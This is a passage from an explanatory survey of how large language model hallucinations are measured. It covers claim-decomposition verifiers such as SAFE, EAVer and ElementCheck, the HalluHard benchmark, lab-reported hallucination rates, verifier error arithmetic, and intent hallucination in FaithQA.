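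This method is thorough but requires many model calls and searches. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*EAVer*, 2026) calculate that a single claim can take 13 calls to a model or search engine: two to make the claim self-contained and check its relevance, five to write queries, five to search and one to reach a verdict. In their tests, SAFE made an average of 107 searches per response.

VeriScore narrowed what counts as a claim to verifiable statements, leaving out opinions and other content that nobody can check. It made 19 searches per response in the same tests. FIRE, another successor, searches on each claim only until it has enough evidence to judge it, and made 38 searches per response.

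VeriFastScore changed the order of the stages by gathering evidence for all the sentences in a response before breaking any of them into claims. A model trained for this task on roughly 9,000 synthetic examples then extracts and judges the claims in a single step. VeriFastScore used 16 searches per response, the fewest of these earlier systems.

### EAVer: grouping claims and searching only when unsure

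Even with these savings, a pipeline often retrieves the same pages repeatedly. Searches for all four checkable claims about the quarter-final would probably return the same match reports. Zheng and colleagues found that 24% to 67% of the links that earlier claim-by-claim systems retrieved for a response were repeats. Storing past queries does not solve this, because differently worded queries can return the same pages.

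EAVer is a single model that manages the whole process. It lists the claims in a response and labels each one with the person or thing it concerns and with the model's confidence (high, medium or low) that it can judge the claim. Claims about the same person or thing form a group. If the model is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them all from memory. Otherwise it runs a focused search for the group, writes a short memo of what it found, and uses the memo to judge every claim. The memo stays in the model's working text, so the model can also use it to judge later claims.

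The researchers trained small models to do this using demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model from Anthropic. Claude was given responses with the correct label for every claim and demonstrated the full procedure, including real searches. The researchers discarded demonstrations that broke the format, contained too many searches or revealed that the model already knew the labels, which left 1,447. The small models did not have access to the correct labels when tested.

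The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, whose labels come from human annotators. Macro-F1 is the average of two F-scores, one for supported claims and one for unsupported claims, so a verifier cannot do well by approving every claim. The last column gives the share of unsupported claims that each system approved. The search counts are averages over this dataset and one other.

| System | Searches per response | Macro-F1 (%) | Unsupported claims approved (%) |
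|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | 62 | 66 |
| VeriScore | 19 | 61 | 50 |
| FIRE | 38 | 69 | 48 |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 65 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0 | 71 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72 | 42 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3 | 74 | 36 |

EAVer has the best macro-F1 and makes about 80% fewer searches than VeriFastScore, but it leads a strong model working from memory by only two points. Zheng and colleagues ran the prompted pipelines, such as SAFE and FIRE, with GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 had a higher macro-F1 alone, without search, than the pipelines did. Search did make FIRE and VeriScore less likely to approve unsupported claims. FIRE approved 48% of them, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1 alone. On the second dataset, the test set released with VeriFastScore, the prompted pipelines beat GPT-4.1 alone by two to four points.

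The scoring method probably makes EAVer look somewhat better than it is. It scores a system's verdict on a claim only if the claim's wording resembles that of one on the annotators' list. FIRE splits responses into claims differently from the annotators, so its macro-F1 is based on fewer claims, which may be unrepresentative. EAVer learned from demonstrations that copied annotated claims word for word. Those claims came from another dataset, but EAVer may still have learned to split responses in a way that produces more matches.

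On VeriFastScore's test set, EAVer had a higher macro-F1 than VeriFastScore (73% versus 71%) but approved more of the unsupported claims (42% versus 38%). Zheng and colleagues tried to reduce such approvals by training further on 794 pairs of transcripts that differed only in their verdicts. In a version of EAVer built on Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, the share of unsupported claims approved fell from 39% to 34%.

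Letting the model decide when to search also depends on how reliable its confidence ratings are. EAVer's verdicts were right for 85% of high-confidence claims, 67% of medium-confidence claims and 80% of low-confidence claims. The researchers suspect that medium-confidence claims are deceptively familiar and lead to vague searches. In their example, "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922", relevant pages mention both 1921, the year of the prize, and 1922, the year he received it, so a verifier can easily misread them. Low-confidence claims tend to contain unusual names, which make searches precise. Still, removing the confidence rule raised EAVer's searches per response on FaStFact-Bench from 4.1 to 7.7 and lowered its macro-F1 by about two points.

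### ElementCheck: starting from the sentence

EAVer keeps atomic claims but makes checking them less work. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *ElementCheck* that decomposition can itself cause problems, because a language model may split a sentence too finely or change its meaning. Their system checks whole sentences and examines their parts only when the sentence structure is complicated.

After setting aside sentences with nothing to check, a language model lists the entities in each remaining sentence and notes which pairs the sentence explicitly links. Each linked pair is an element, and the elements form a graph with entities as points and links as lines. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the whole sentence against ten search snippets. Otherwise, it judges each element separately, with the full sentence as context.

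In the reply about the quarter-final, the sentence about Weghorst might produce a chain from "Dutch captain" to "Weghorst", then to "both goals", "the second" and "free kick". Its ends are four links apart, so the verifier would check the elements individually and reject the link between Weghorst and the captaincy.

The system rejects a sentence if it rejects any element of it, and passes the sentence if the evidence supports every element. If the evidence settles only some elements, the system rewrites the undecided part as a new claim and searches again.

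ElementCheck judges whole sentences, so its verdicts are coarser than FActScore's. It would reject the entire sentence about Weghorst, even though he scored both goals and the second came from a free kick. For this reason, Min and colleagues abandoned the sentence as a unit. ElementCheck is therefore better suited to finding sentences that need correction than to measuring how much of an answer is right.

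To test verifiers at this level, Wang and colleagues built a dataset, FastFact-Sent, from FaStFact-Bench. GPT-5.1 matched each of 6,953 human-labelled claims to the sentence it came from, and the reliable matches gave 5,020 labelled sentences from 380 responses. Two people reviewed 500 of the matches; one agreed with GPT-5.1 on 97% of them and the other on 95%.

The researchers compared systems on this and two scientific datasets. They multiplied each system's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported sentences and its accuracy on the rest, by its coverage, the share of sentences that received a verdict. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, ElementCheck scored 52.4%, SAFE 51.6% and VeriScore 47.4%. VeriFastScore, which runs on its own trained model, scored 51.3%. All four did poorly, since tossing a coin for every sentence would score 50%. With a much larger model,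 Qwen3-235B, ElementCheck scored 65.9% and VeriScore 54.1%.

Part of ElementCheck's advantage comes from covering more sentences. On 2,468 FastFact-Sent sentences that both systems covered, again with GPT-4o-mini, VeriScore was slightly better at telling supported sentences from the rest, with a balanced accuracy of 74.4% to ElementCheck's 73.8%. ElementCheck was better, by 57.1% to 51.8%, at the harder task of also telling sentences the evidence contradicts from those it leaves undecided.

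The graph contributes little. In a version that ignored the graph, the second search raised balanced accuracy from 55% to 70%, mainly because the verifier caught 52% of the unsupported sentences instead of 16%. Using the graph cut the share of sentences that needed a second search from 59% to 21%, with no loss of accuracy. But when the researchers fixed the share of sentences given the detailed check, choosing them by their graphs was less than one percentage point better than choosing them at random.

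On FastFact-Sent, ElementCheck made about 21 searches per response, VeriFastScore about 20, VeriScore 34 and SAFE 94. EAVer made about 4 on largely the same responses, so sharing evidence between claims appears to save far more searching than keeping sentences whole.

### HalluHard: do the citations support the claims?

These systems look for evidence wherever they can find it. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues instead require the model to say where each claim comes from. They built this test because older ones had become too easy. On LongFact, for example, which asks about well-documented subjects, OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% even without web search.

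HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question is whether a court would admit a witness's account of what a mechanic on trial for assault said the night before. After each of the tested model's first two responses, another language model generates the user's follow-up question from the conversation so far, so each conversation has three responses. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources within the text.

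A language model extracts the claims together with their citations. For each claim, it plans up to five rounds of searching and stops early once it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, which uses only search snippets, the system opens web pages and PDFs in full and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant passages. It returns two verdicts, one on whether the cited source exists and is correctly described, and one on whether the source supports the claim.

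A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper. The citation was correct, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time. This definition covers more than false claims, because a true claim also fails if the model attaches it to an invented source.

The judge checks the response to a coding question as a whole instead of claim by claim, because code seldom comes with citations and a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the response. It looks for packages, imports or function calls that do not exist. If it finds even one, the entire response counts as a hallucination.

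The table shows hallucination rates for two leading models at the start of 2026. The coding figures are percentages of responses, while the figures for the other fields are percentages of claims. The average in the last row mixes the two.

| Field | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking), web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
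| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped greatly in research and medicine, where a model without it had to cite papers and guidelines from memory. Its effect elsewhere was mixed, with hallucination rates rising slightly for GPT-5.2 in law and for Claude in coding.

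Search eliminated most invented sources. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty citation fell from 28% to 6%, but 52% of its claims were still not supported by the cited source. With search, 7% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations were faulty and 30% of its claims lacked support. Fan and colleagues attribute much of the remaining problem to the models being unable to open PDFs from the links they found. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. This probably explains part of the gap between them, and it means a model can lower its rate of unsupported claims by citing easier sources.

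These rates are not comparable with those from LongFact. GPT-5 (thinking) hallucinated in 65% of cases on HalluHard without search, while models from the same family had rates of around 1% on LongFact. HalluHard's questions are harder and more specialised, and its standard is stricter. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source that the model cited does not support it, although a search of the whole web would confirm many such claims.

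The rates depend on a judge that is usually but not always right. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from 10 research responses. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. HalluHard's judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9% of claims, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. Ten responses from one field are a small basis for judging a system that also evaluates legal and medical claims.

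To keep costs down, the researchers used 100 questions from each of the three citation-based fields and checked five randomly chosen claims per response. Checking only five claims stops long answers from dominating the total. The researchers suggest that it also reduces the advantage of writing short, uninformative answers. But a random sample of claims has, on average, the same share of errors as the full response, so a model that makes only a few safe claims still scores better.

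In the fields with citations, hallucinations became more common as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared in later ones, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In coding, hallucinations became less common, probably because follow-up questions were narrower ("fix this function") and gave models fewer chances to make things up.

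More reasoning before answering did not consistently lower the hallucination rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at the low setting, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's stayed between 45% and 46% at every setting. Both models made more claims and cited more sources at higher settings, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

### What the laboratories measure

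AI companies publish their own hallucination measurements, usually in a system card, a document on a model's safety and performance released with the model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate evaluations of factual and input hallucinations, and tests of whether the model accepts false premises. OpenAI has at times reported hallucination rates per claim.

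For the GPT-5 generation, OpenAI used the prompts from LongFact and FActScore. It charted average hallucination rates from 0.8% to 37.7% for seven models with browsing disabled. With browsing enabled, it charted five of the seven, none above 5.7%.

A rate per claim looks much better than a rate per response. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 Thinking reports that 0.8% of claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. If each claim has a probability *e* of being false, independently of the others, a response with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability

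1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

With *e* = 0.8% and 20 claims, the chance of at least one false claim is about 15%. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure, and OpenAI's 5.8% counts only major errors. The rate per response is the relevant one if a single false claim makes an answer a hallucination, but the rate per claim is closer to what a reader needs to judge how far to trust a particular sentence.

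Some announcements give only relative improvements. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on prompts about medicine, law and finance. Without the original rate, readers can't tell whether the rate fell from 40% to 19% or from 2% to just under 1%. If the figure compares the number of false claims rather than the share of claims that are false, shorter answers would also reduce that number.

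OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures errors per response. The test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI checks whether the new model's response contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is much less likely to repeat the reported ones.

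Conversations like these reflect what people really ask, but they were chosen to be unusually difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't indicate how often errors occur in everyday use. The selection may also favour newer models, because if some of the reported errors were Sol's own, the test would include questions Sol was known to have got wrong.

Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench, a test of medical answers in the same card, which is the opposite of length's effect on factual precision. HealthBench awards points for meeting criteria on a list, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore deducts points from answers longer than 2,000 characters, which lowers Astra's score on the version for clinicians from 68.2 to 64.7.

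Astra's launch post also listed hallucination rates, at first 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) in Fortune. Within hours OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day it had restored the original ones. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test setup, and that it made the changes to give its best estimates. A variation of two points is as large as Astra's revised rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

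## Which errors do claim checks miss, and which do they invent?

A claim check misses an error when it approves a false claim, and invents one when it rejects a true claim. Both mistakes can begin at any stage of the pipeline. Later stages rarely correct them, because the verifier usually receives only one claim and a few passages. It may be unable to detect that the claim has lost a qualification or that the passages concern a different match.

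### Splitting an answer into claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires a claim to make sense on its own, to be true if the original text is true, and to keep the meaning it had in context. "Weghorst scored two goals" is easy to understand, but it no longer specifies the match.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined texts that a verifier judged correctly as a whole but wrongly after a language model split them into claims. They found four kinds of splitting error. The model may leave out context, such as a key detail or the causal link between two events. It may write ambiguous claims, with an unclear "he" or "this event". It may over-split, which produces repetition and fragments of simple facts. Or it may alter the meaning, for example by adding something not in the text. FActScore's prompt, which asks for the smallest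 possible facts, led to much more over-splitting. VeriScore's prompt, which asks only for verifiable statements, more often lost context.

A later check by hand found far fewer problems. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to split responses into claims, and two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 responses. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the response. Thirteen (3.2%), or nearly one per response, needed the surrounding text to make sense, and the model missed three claims. The responses were biographies and collections of facts about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements, where little depends on how one statement relates to the next. The researchers also did not count repetition or over-splitting, so the claims could still contain many of the errors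 that Hu and colleagues describe.

Even splitting an answer faithfully doesn't determine how small each claim should be, and the score depends on that choice. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2026) discusses a news report about a man with measles who had died. Doctors had not established whether measles killed him, and an inquest had yet to open. A one-sentence summary stated that he had died of measles and that the inquest had already opened.

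Splitting the summary into claims as FActScore does gives five claims, and the report supports only one. "The man died of measles" counts as wholly unsupported, although the man did die. Cattan and colleagues split the summary into question-and-answer pairs that each express a single relation, such as "Who died? A man" and "How did someone die? From measles". The report supports 7 of the 12 pairs they list. The summary's factual precision is therefore 20% when measured by claims and 58% when measured by question-and-answer pairs.

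Grading larger units of text lowers the score. When Bouchard and colleagues graded biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were, mainly because a sentence with one wrong detail counts as wrong. The figure for claims also excludes subjective claims.

### Does splitting help at all?

A factual precision score requires splitting the text into claims, since the score is a share of claims. But many fact-checking systems need only one verdict on a whole text and could skip this step. Hu and colleagues tested whether they should skip it. The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, on WICE, a set of statements from Wikipedia, and on FELM, a set of ChatGPT responses. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim.

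| Texts | Verifier | No splitting | FActScore's prompt | VeriScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WICE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 56.9 | 52.2 |
| WICE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 57.9 | 67.3 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and hurts strong ones. Short claims are easier to judge, but each additional claim adds another chance of a bad split or a bad search. A strong verifier gains less from the easier claims and is exposed to the same errors. The table only partly supports this conclusion. Results with FActScore's prompt roughly follow the pattern, but VeriScore's prompt lowered the weakest verifier's accuracy on WICE and raised the strongest verifier's accuracy on FELM.

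Errors in splitting answers into claims caused much of the loss in accuracy. When a model checked FActScore's claims for the four kinds of error and revised them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy without splitting.

The number of claims matters too. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared splitters across six test settings. FActScore's prompt produced 22.9 claims per text on average and DyDecomp, a system that learns when to split, produced 1.7, but both led to a macro-F1 of about 66%. The researchers trained their own splitter partly by rewarding it when the verifier reached the right verdict. It produced 8.1 claims per text and raised macro-F1 to 72%.

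Other results contradict the idea that strong models should avoid splitting claims. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) told models to split a claim, look for evidence on each part in a supplied source, and then combine the results. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points for four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It rose by about half as much for four ordinary models, though all four became less accurate on summaries.

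This may be because Eliav and colleagues' models performed every step themselves, with the whole claim in view. A more rigid method, in which the parts lose that context, can lower accuracy. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had models divide claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and seek evidence for each part. On FEVER, a set of mostly short claims, this cut the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, from 88.7% to 61.1%. Accuracy rose to 78.7% when the model again compared the evidence with the full claim.

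Whether splitting a claim helps can also depend on the evidence supplied with each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators picked out by hand the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. Splitting improved the model's verdicts when each small claim came with its own sentences. When every claim came with the same full set of articles, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. Because the sentences were selected by hand, the improvement shows what excellent retrieval could achieve, and ordinary search results may not produce it.

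Most of the models in these studies are small or old, so the results do not show whether today's best verifiers benefit from splitting claims. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature for when splitting a claim preserves its truth.

### Missing, outdated and mismatched evidence

Sometimes the evidence does not exist yet. Akhter and colleagues used only articles published within about two days of each news event to reproduce what a fact-checker could have known at the time. Their annotators could neither confirm nor refute 34% of the small claims.

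Evaluations treat unverifiable claims in opposite ways. FActScore labels a claim that the source does not mention "not supported", which lowers the score. In its main results, *JointCQ* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts an unverifiable claim as no hallucination, which makes the answer look better. A model that writes about obscure subjects could therefore appear unreliable under FActScore and accurate under *JointCQ*.

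A poor search can also miss evidence that exists. Xu and colleagues trained a model to write a search query along with each claim. When they searched with the claims themselves instead, their system's F-score for detecting hallucinated sentences fell by 4.8 points. Claims seldom work well as queries, because a claim needs enough detail to be unambiguous and a query should be short and focused.

Claim checks can also go wrong when they rely on old pages. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that new information seldom comes with a statement that the old information no longer holds. A search for the head of a company may return an article that was correct when it was written but names the former head. A verifier that relies on this article will approve the former head's name and may reject the current one.

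Passages about the wrong person or event can be especially convincing because they share so many words with the claim. Suppose an answer about the 2022 World Cup match between Argentina and the Netherlands says that Argentina won a semi-final on penalties. The 2022 match was a quarter-final, but Argentina did beat the Netherlands on penalties in a semi-final in 2014. If a search returns reports of the 2014 match, a verifier that overlooks the year will approve the false claim. Dey and Collomosse found that a final check could reject some bad combinations of evidence but could not repair a case in which the earlier steps had never selected the right person or event.

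### Verdicts that the evidence does not justify

A verifier that has relevant passages can still combine them wrongly. Consider the false claim "Nahuel Molina scored from a rehearsed free kick deep in stoppage time." One passage reports that Molina scored, and another describes a goal from a rehearsed free kick deep in stoppage time. Each part of the claim has support, but the passages describe different goals, and Weghorst scored the one from the free kick.

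Dey and Collomosse call this an aggregation error. In their classification, the evidence can also concern the wrong entity, or the right entity but the wrong date, quantity or action. A passage can also appear to support the claim only when read without the surrounding text, which may contain a condition or an exception.

Counting correct verdicts does not reveal these problems, because a verifier can reach the right verdict from the wrong passage. In one of the researchers' examples, a system correctly labels a claim as supported but cites text that gives a different date. They therefore measure the share of a system's "supported" verdicts that cite text supporting the claim. A second model judges whether the text supports the claim. Compared with evidence chosen by people, its scores separated good evidence from bad with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

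On DP, a dataset of claims with evidence from several documents, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict 67% of the time, but only 30% of its "supported" verdicts cited text that justified them. Dividing the claims into who, what, when and so on raised the share of justified verdicts to 73% but lowered accuracy to 51%. A system can raise that share by marking very few claims as supported, so both numbers are needed to judge it.

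A program can judge some numerical claims. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that compares financial claims with data from company filings and uses a logic solver to check the arithmetic. VeriFin approved none of 600 incorrect claims, while other systems approved between 6 and 92. The method works because the claims reduce to calculations on known figures.

### Misleading answers made of true claims

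Suppose a model describes the quarter-final in three sentences: "Virgil van Dijk's penalty was saved. Wout Weghorst scored from a rehearsed free kick deep in stoppage time. The match finished 2–2."

Each sentence is true, so a claim check would give the answer 100%. But a reader is likely to conclude that van Dijk missed a penalty during the match and that Weghorst's goal made up for it. Van Dijk's penalty came later, in the shootout. The answer leaves out the shootout and the fact that the Netherlands lost. It also emphasizes a late Dutch goal and leaves out both Argentine goals, which makes the result sound better for the Dutch than it was.

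The error lies in what the sentences imply together, so checking them separately misses it. *SoK* likewise notes that splitting a text can preserve its truth without preserving what it implies. A splitter could add the claim "Weghorst scored after van Dijk's penalty", which the verifier would reject. But it would first have to predict what readers will infer, and different readers infer different things. Claim checks can also pass a true answer to a different question.

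Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, measured how badly checkers handle false links between events. A language model listed the events in each of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. The researchers shuffled each list, and the model wrote a fluent story in which the events happened in the new order, which could turn an effect into a cause. People who read a sample confirmed that almost all the stories kept the original events but changed the overall meaning.

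The researchers then measured how often a checker scored an accurate summary above a shuffled one. FActScore did so 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4o-mini did best, at 64.2%, when it compared the whole summary with the source. Its rate was 68.8% on heavily shuffled stories but only 58.6% when the order had barely changed.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan also built a checker, DoveScore, that verifies the order of events as well as the individual facts. It performed more than 8% better than the other checkers that split texts. In the football example, it might detect the false order, but it would not detect the missing result.

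### What an imperfect verifier does to the score

Verifier errors do not simply cancel out, and when most claims are true, false alarms can dominate the total. Suppose a share *e* of a model's claims is false. The verifier flags a share *s* of the false claims, correctly, and a share *f* of the true ones, wrongly. The measured hallucination rate is then

*m* = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a verifier that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones will flag 40 false claims and 95 true ones. The measured rate of false claims is then 13.5% instead of 5%, and about 70% of the flagged claims are true.

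Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can correct the result by solving the equation for *e*:

*e* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Here that gives (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 5%. When errors are rare, a small mistake in *f* changes the estimate considerably. If the researchers believed that *f* was 8% instead of 10%, they would estimate a rate of 7.6%, and if they believed it was 12%, they would estimate 2.2%. Measuring *s* is also difficult, because a random sample of 200 claims would contain only about ten false ones.

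The same verifier can understate the errors of a weaker model. If half the claims were false, it would mark only 45% as false. The false claims it misses and the true claims it rejects cancel out when a third of the claims are false. A checker that produced accurate totals for the models of 2023 may therefore overstate the errors of more accurate ones.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the measured rates themselves. If the verifier has the same error rates on both models, the one with more false claims still gets the higher measured rate, but the gap shrinks. Models with true rates of 5% and 10% would have measured rates of 13.5% and 17%. The ranking can change if one model writes about subjects on which the verifier makes more mistakes.

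False alarms matter most under the rule that a single false claim makes the whole answer a hallucination. Suppose an answer contains 20 true claims and the verifier wrongly flags only 2% of true claims. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%.

With a false alarm rate of 10%, it would be 88%. In practice one misleading page can cause several false alarms in the same answer, which lowers these figures.

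### Testing the checkers

Researchers can test how sensitive a checker is by giving it answers with known errors. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, took 100 questions with reference answers from a dataset of Google searches. For each question, they had a language model paraphrase the answer and then produce four increasingly corrupted versions, with wrong dates, names and details. A good checker's scores should fall steadily with each version.

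RAGAS, a toolkit whose factual correctness measure splits both the answer and the reference into claims, followed the corruption more closely than models that gave each answer a single score. Its correlation was −0.87, compared with −0.62 to −0.74 for the single-score judges (−1 would be a perfect match). Some of this advantage could have come from the stronger model behind RAGAS. But when Llama 3.3 70B split the answers and a small model judged the claims, the correlation was −0.83, compared with −0.74 when Llama scored the answers directly.

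The test suits claim checkers because swapping a date or name creates the kind of error they isolate best. It does little to measure whether they notice an answer to a different question. To keep the corrupted answers on topic, the method doesn't change anything that shares a content word with the question. One of the questions is who the United States won its independence from. The first three corrupted versions contain more and more false details about Independence Day but still mention British rule, and only the last changes it to Spanish rule. Versions that receive very different scores would therefore be equally useful to someone who wanted only that fact.

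Human labels give a more realistic test, but people do not always agree. In Akhter and colleagues' study of rumours, annotators agreed well on whether claims were true, false or unverified (0.81 on a scale that adjusts for chance), but the sentences they chose as evidence overlapped only partly. Gharsallah and colleagues asked two people to compare the model's corrupted answers with ones written by an expert. Both people usually judged the two kinds of answer equally good, but their choices matched barely more often than chance would predict.

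A cheaper approach is to compare one model's verdicts with another's. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade samples of 400 claims or sentences that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. The two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims and 82% to 85% of sentences. Splitting sentences into claims evidently makes verdicts more consistent, but two models can agree on a wrong verdict. When Davidson and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Google on past values of the S&P 500 stock index, each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance.

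### Are models better at verifying facts than producing them?

Using a language model as a verifier makes most sense if it can recognise false statements it might make itself. Davidson and colleagues tested this with invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. They trained eight small and medium-sized models on sentences stating these facts, and at intervals asked each model to supply an answer and to judge whether a given answer was correct.

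The models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more gradually. But after the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models still judged both versions to be true, even though they gave only the new answer when asked an open question.

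Larger commercial models showed similar patterns. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Part of the difference comes from the format, since a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on the score of a game.

Suppose GPT-5.4 separately judges a correct and an incorrect value for one of these scores. If its mistakes are independent, it will accept only the correct value in 70% of cases, only the incorrect one in 2%, both in about 10%, and neither in 18%.

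The models also confused neighbouring facts. When asked whether a song had held a certain position in the American singles chart in a given week, they less often rejected songs that had held it the week before or after than random songs from the top ten. More reasoning did not improve verification overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 declined to answer most open questions about poorly documented facts, but it was not as cautious when judging proposed answers.

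These tests allowed no web search, so they apply most directly to systems that judge some claims from memory, as EAVer does when its confidence is high. GPT-5.4 would be a poor choice for judging claims this way if its error rates on the old basketball scores held for a whole answer. If 5% of the answer's claims were false, the measured hallucination rate would be about 23%, mostly because GPT-5.4 would reject a fifth of the true claims.

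## What does it mean to answer a different question, and how often do models do it?

A true answer to a different question, such as the sentence about Nahuel Molina, can pass a claim check. Researchers have found several forms of this error and begun to measure how often models make it.

### From a dropped condition to a changed task

The table shows five forms. The examples about festivals, the missing article and the missing query come from GPT-4o's replies in tests by Hao and colleagues. The two about football are invented.

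| Form | What the user asks | What the model replies |
|---|---|---|
| A condition dropped | Which festivals older than 1066 do people celebrate only in England? | Midsummer, which is also popular in Scandinavia |
| An entity or date swapped | How did the Netherlands' match against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup end? | An account of their semi-final in 2014 |
| The wrong level of detail | In which minute did Weghorst score his second goal? | "Late in the match" |
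| Missing material invented | Summarise this article (no article is attached) | A fluent summary of an article that does not exist |
| The task changed | How well does this response answer the query, given this article? (the query is missing) | An assessment of how well the response summarises the article |

Some of these errors are easier to spot than others. In its reply about Midsummer, GPT-4o wrote that the festival is widely celebrated in Scandinavia and the Baltic states, so an attentive reader could see that the festival failed the condition. Hao and colleagues repeatedly found replies in which the model acknowledged the mismatch and gave a famous example anyway. An invented summary is more dangerous, because a user who forgot to attach the article may believe the upload worked.

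A user's purpose can imply conditions that the question doesn't state. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) reports that a one-line question about washing a car spread across social media in February 2026. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the car wash is 50 metres away and the user asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which suits the distance, but the user needs to bring the car to have it washed.

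Hao and colleagues' definition of intent hallucination covers all these forms. Let *C(q)* be the set of conditions in a question *q*, and *Ĉ(q)* the set that the model in effect responds to. Ideally the two sets are the same, but they differ if the model omits, replaces or invents a condition. Intent hallucination is the resulting gap between the model's response and an ideal one. They call it omission when the model ignores part of the question, and misinterpretation when it responds to something that the question does not contain.

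Evaluators cannot observe *Ĉ(q)* directly and have to infer it from the response, so they can miss a misreading or infer one that did not happen. A model that overlooks the word "open-play" in the football question will still answer "Wout Weghorst", and the response will not show the mistake. A model that answers "Nahuel Molina" may have ignored the word "Dutch", or it may have interpreted the question correctly and got his nationality wrong.

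### FaithQA

Hao and colleagues built the FaithQA benchmark to provoke these errors. GPT-4 generated its 20,068 queries. A language model checked them, and then human experts did.

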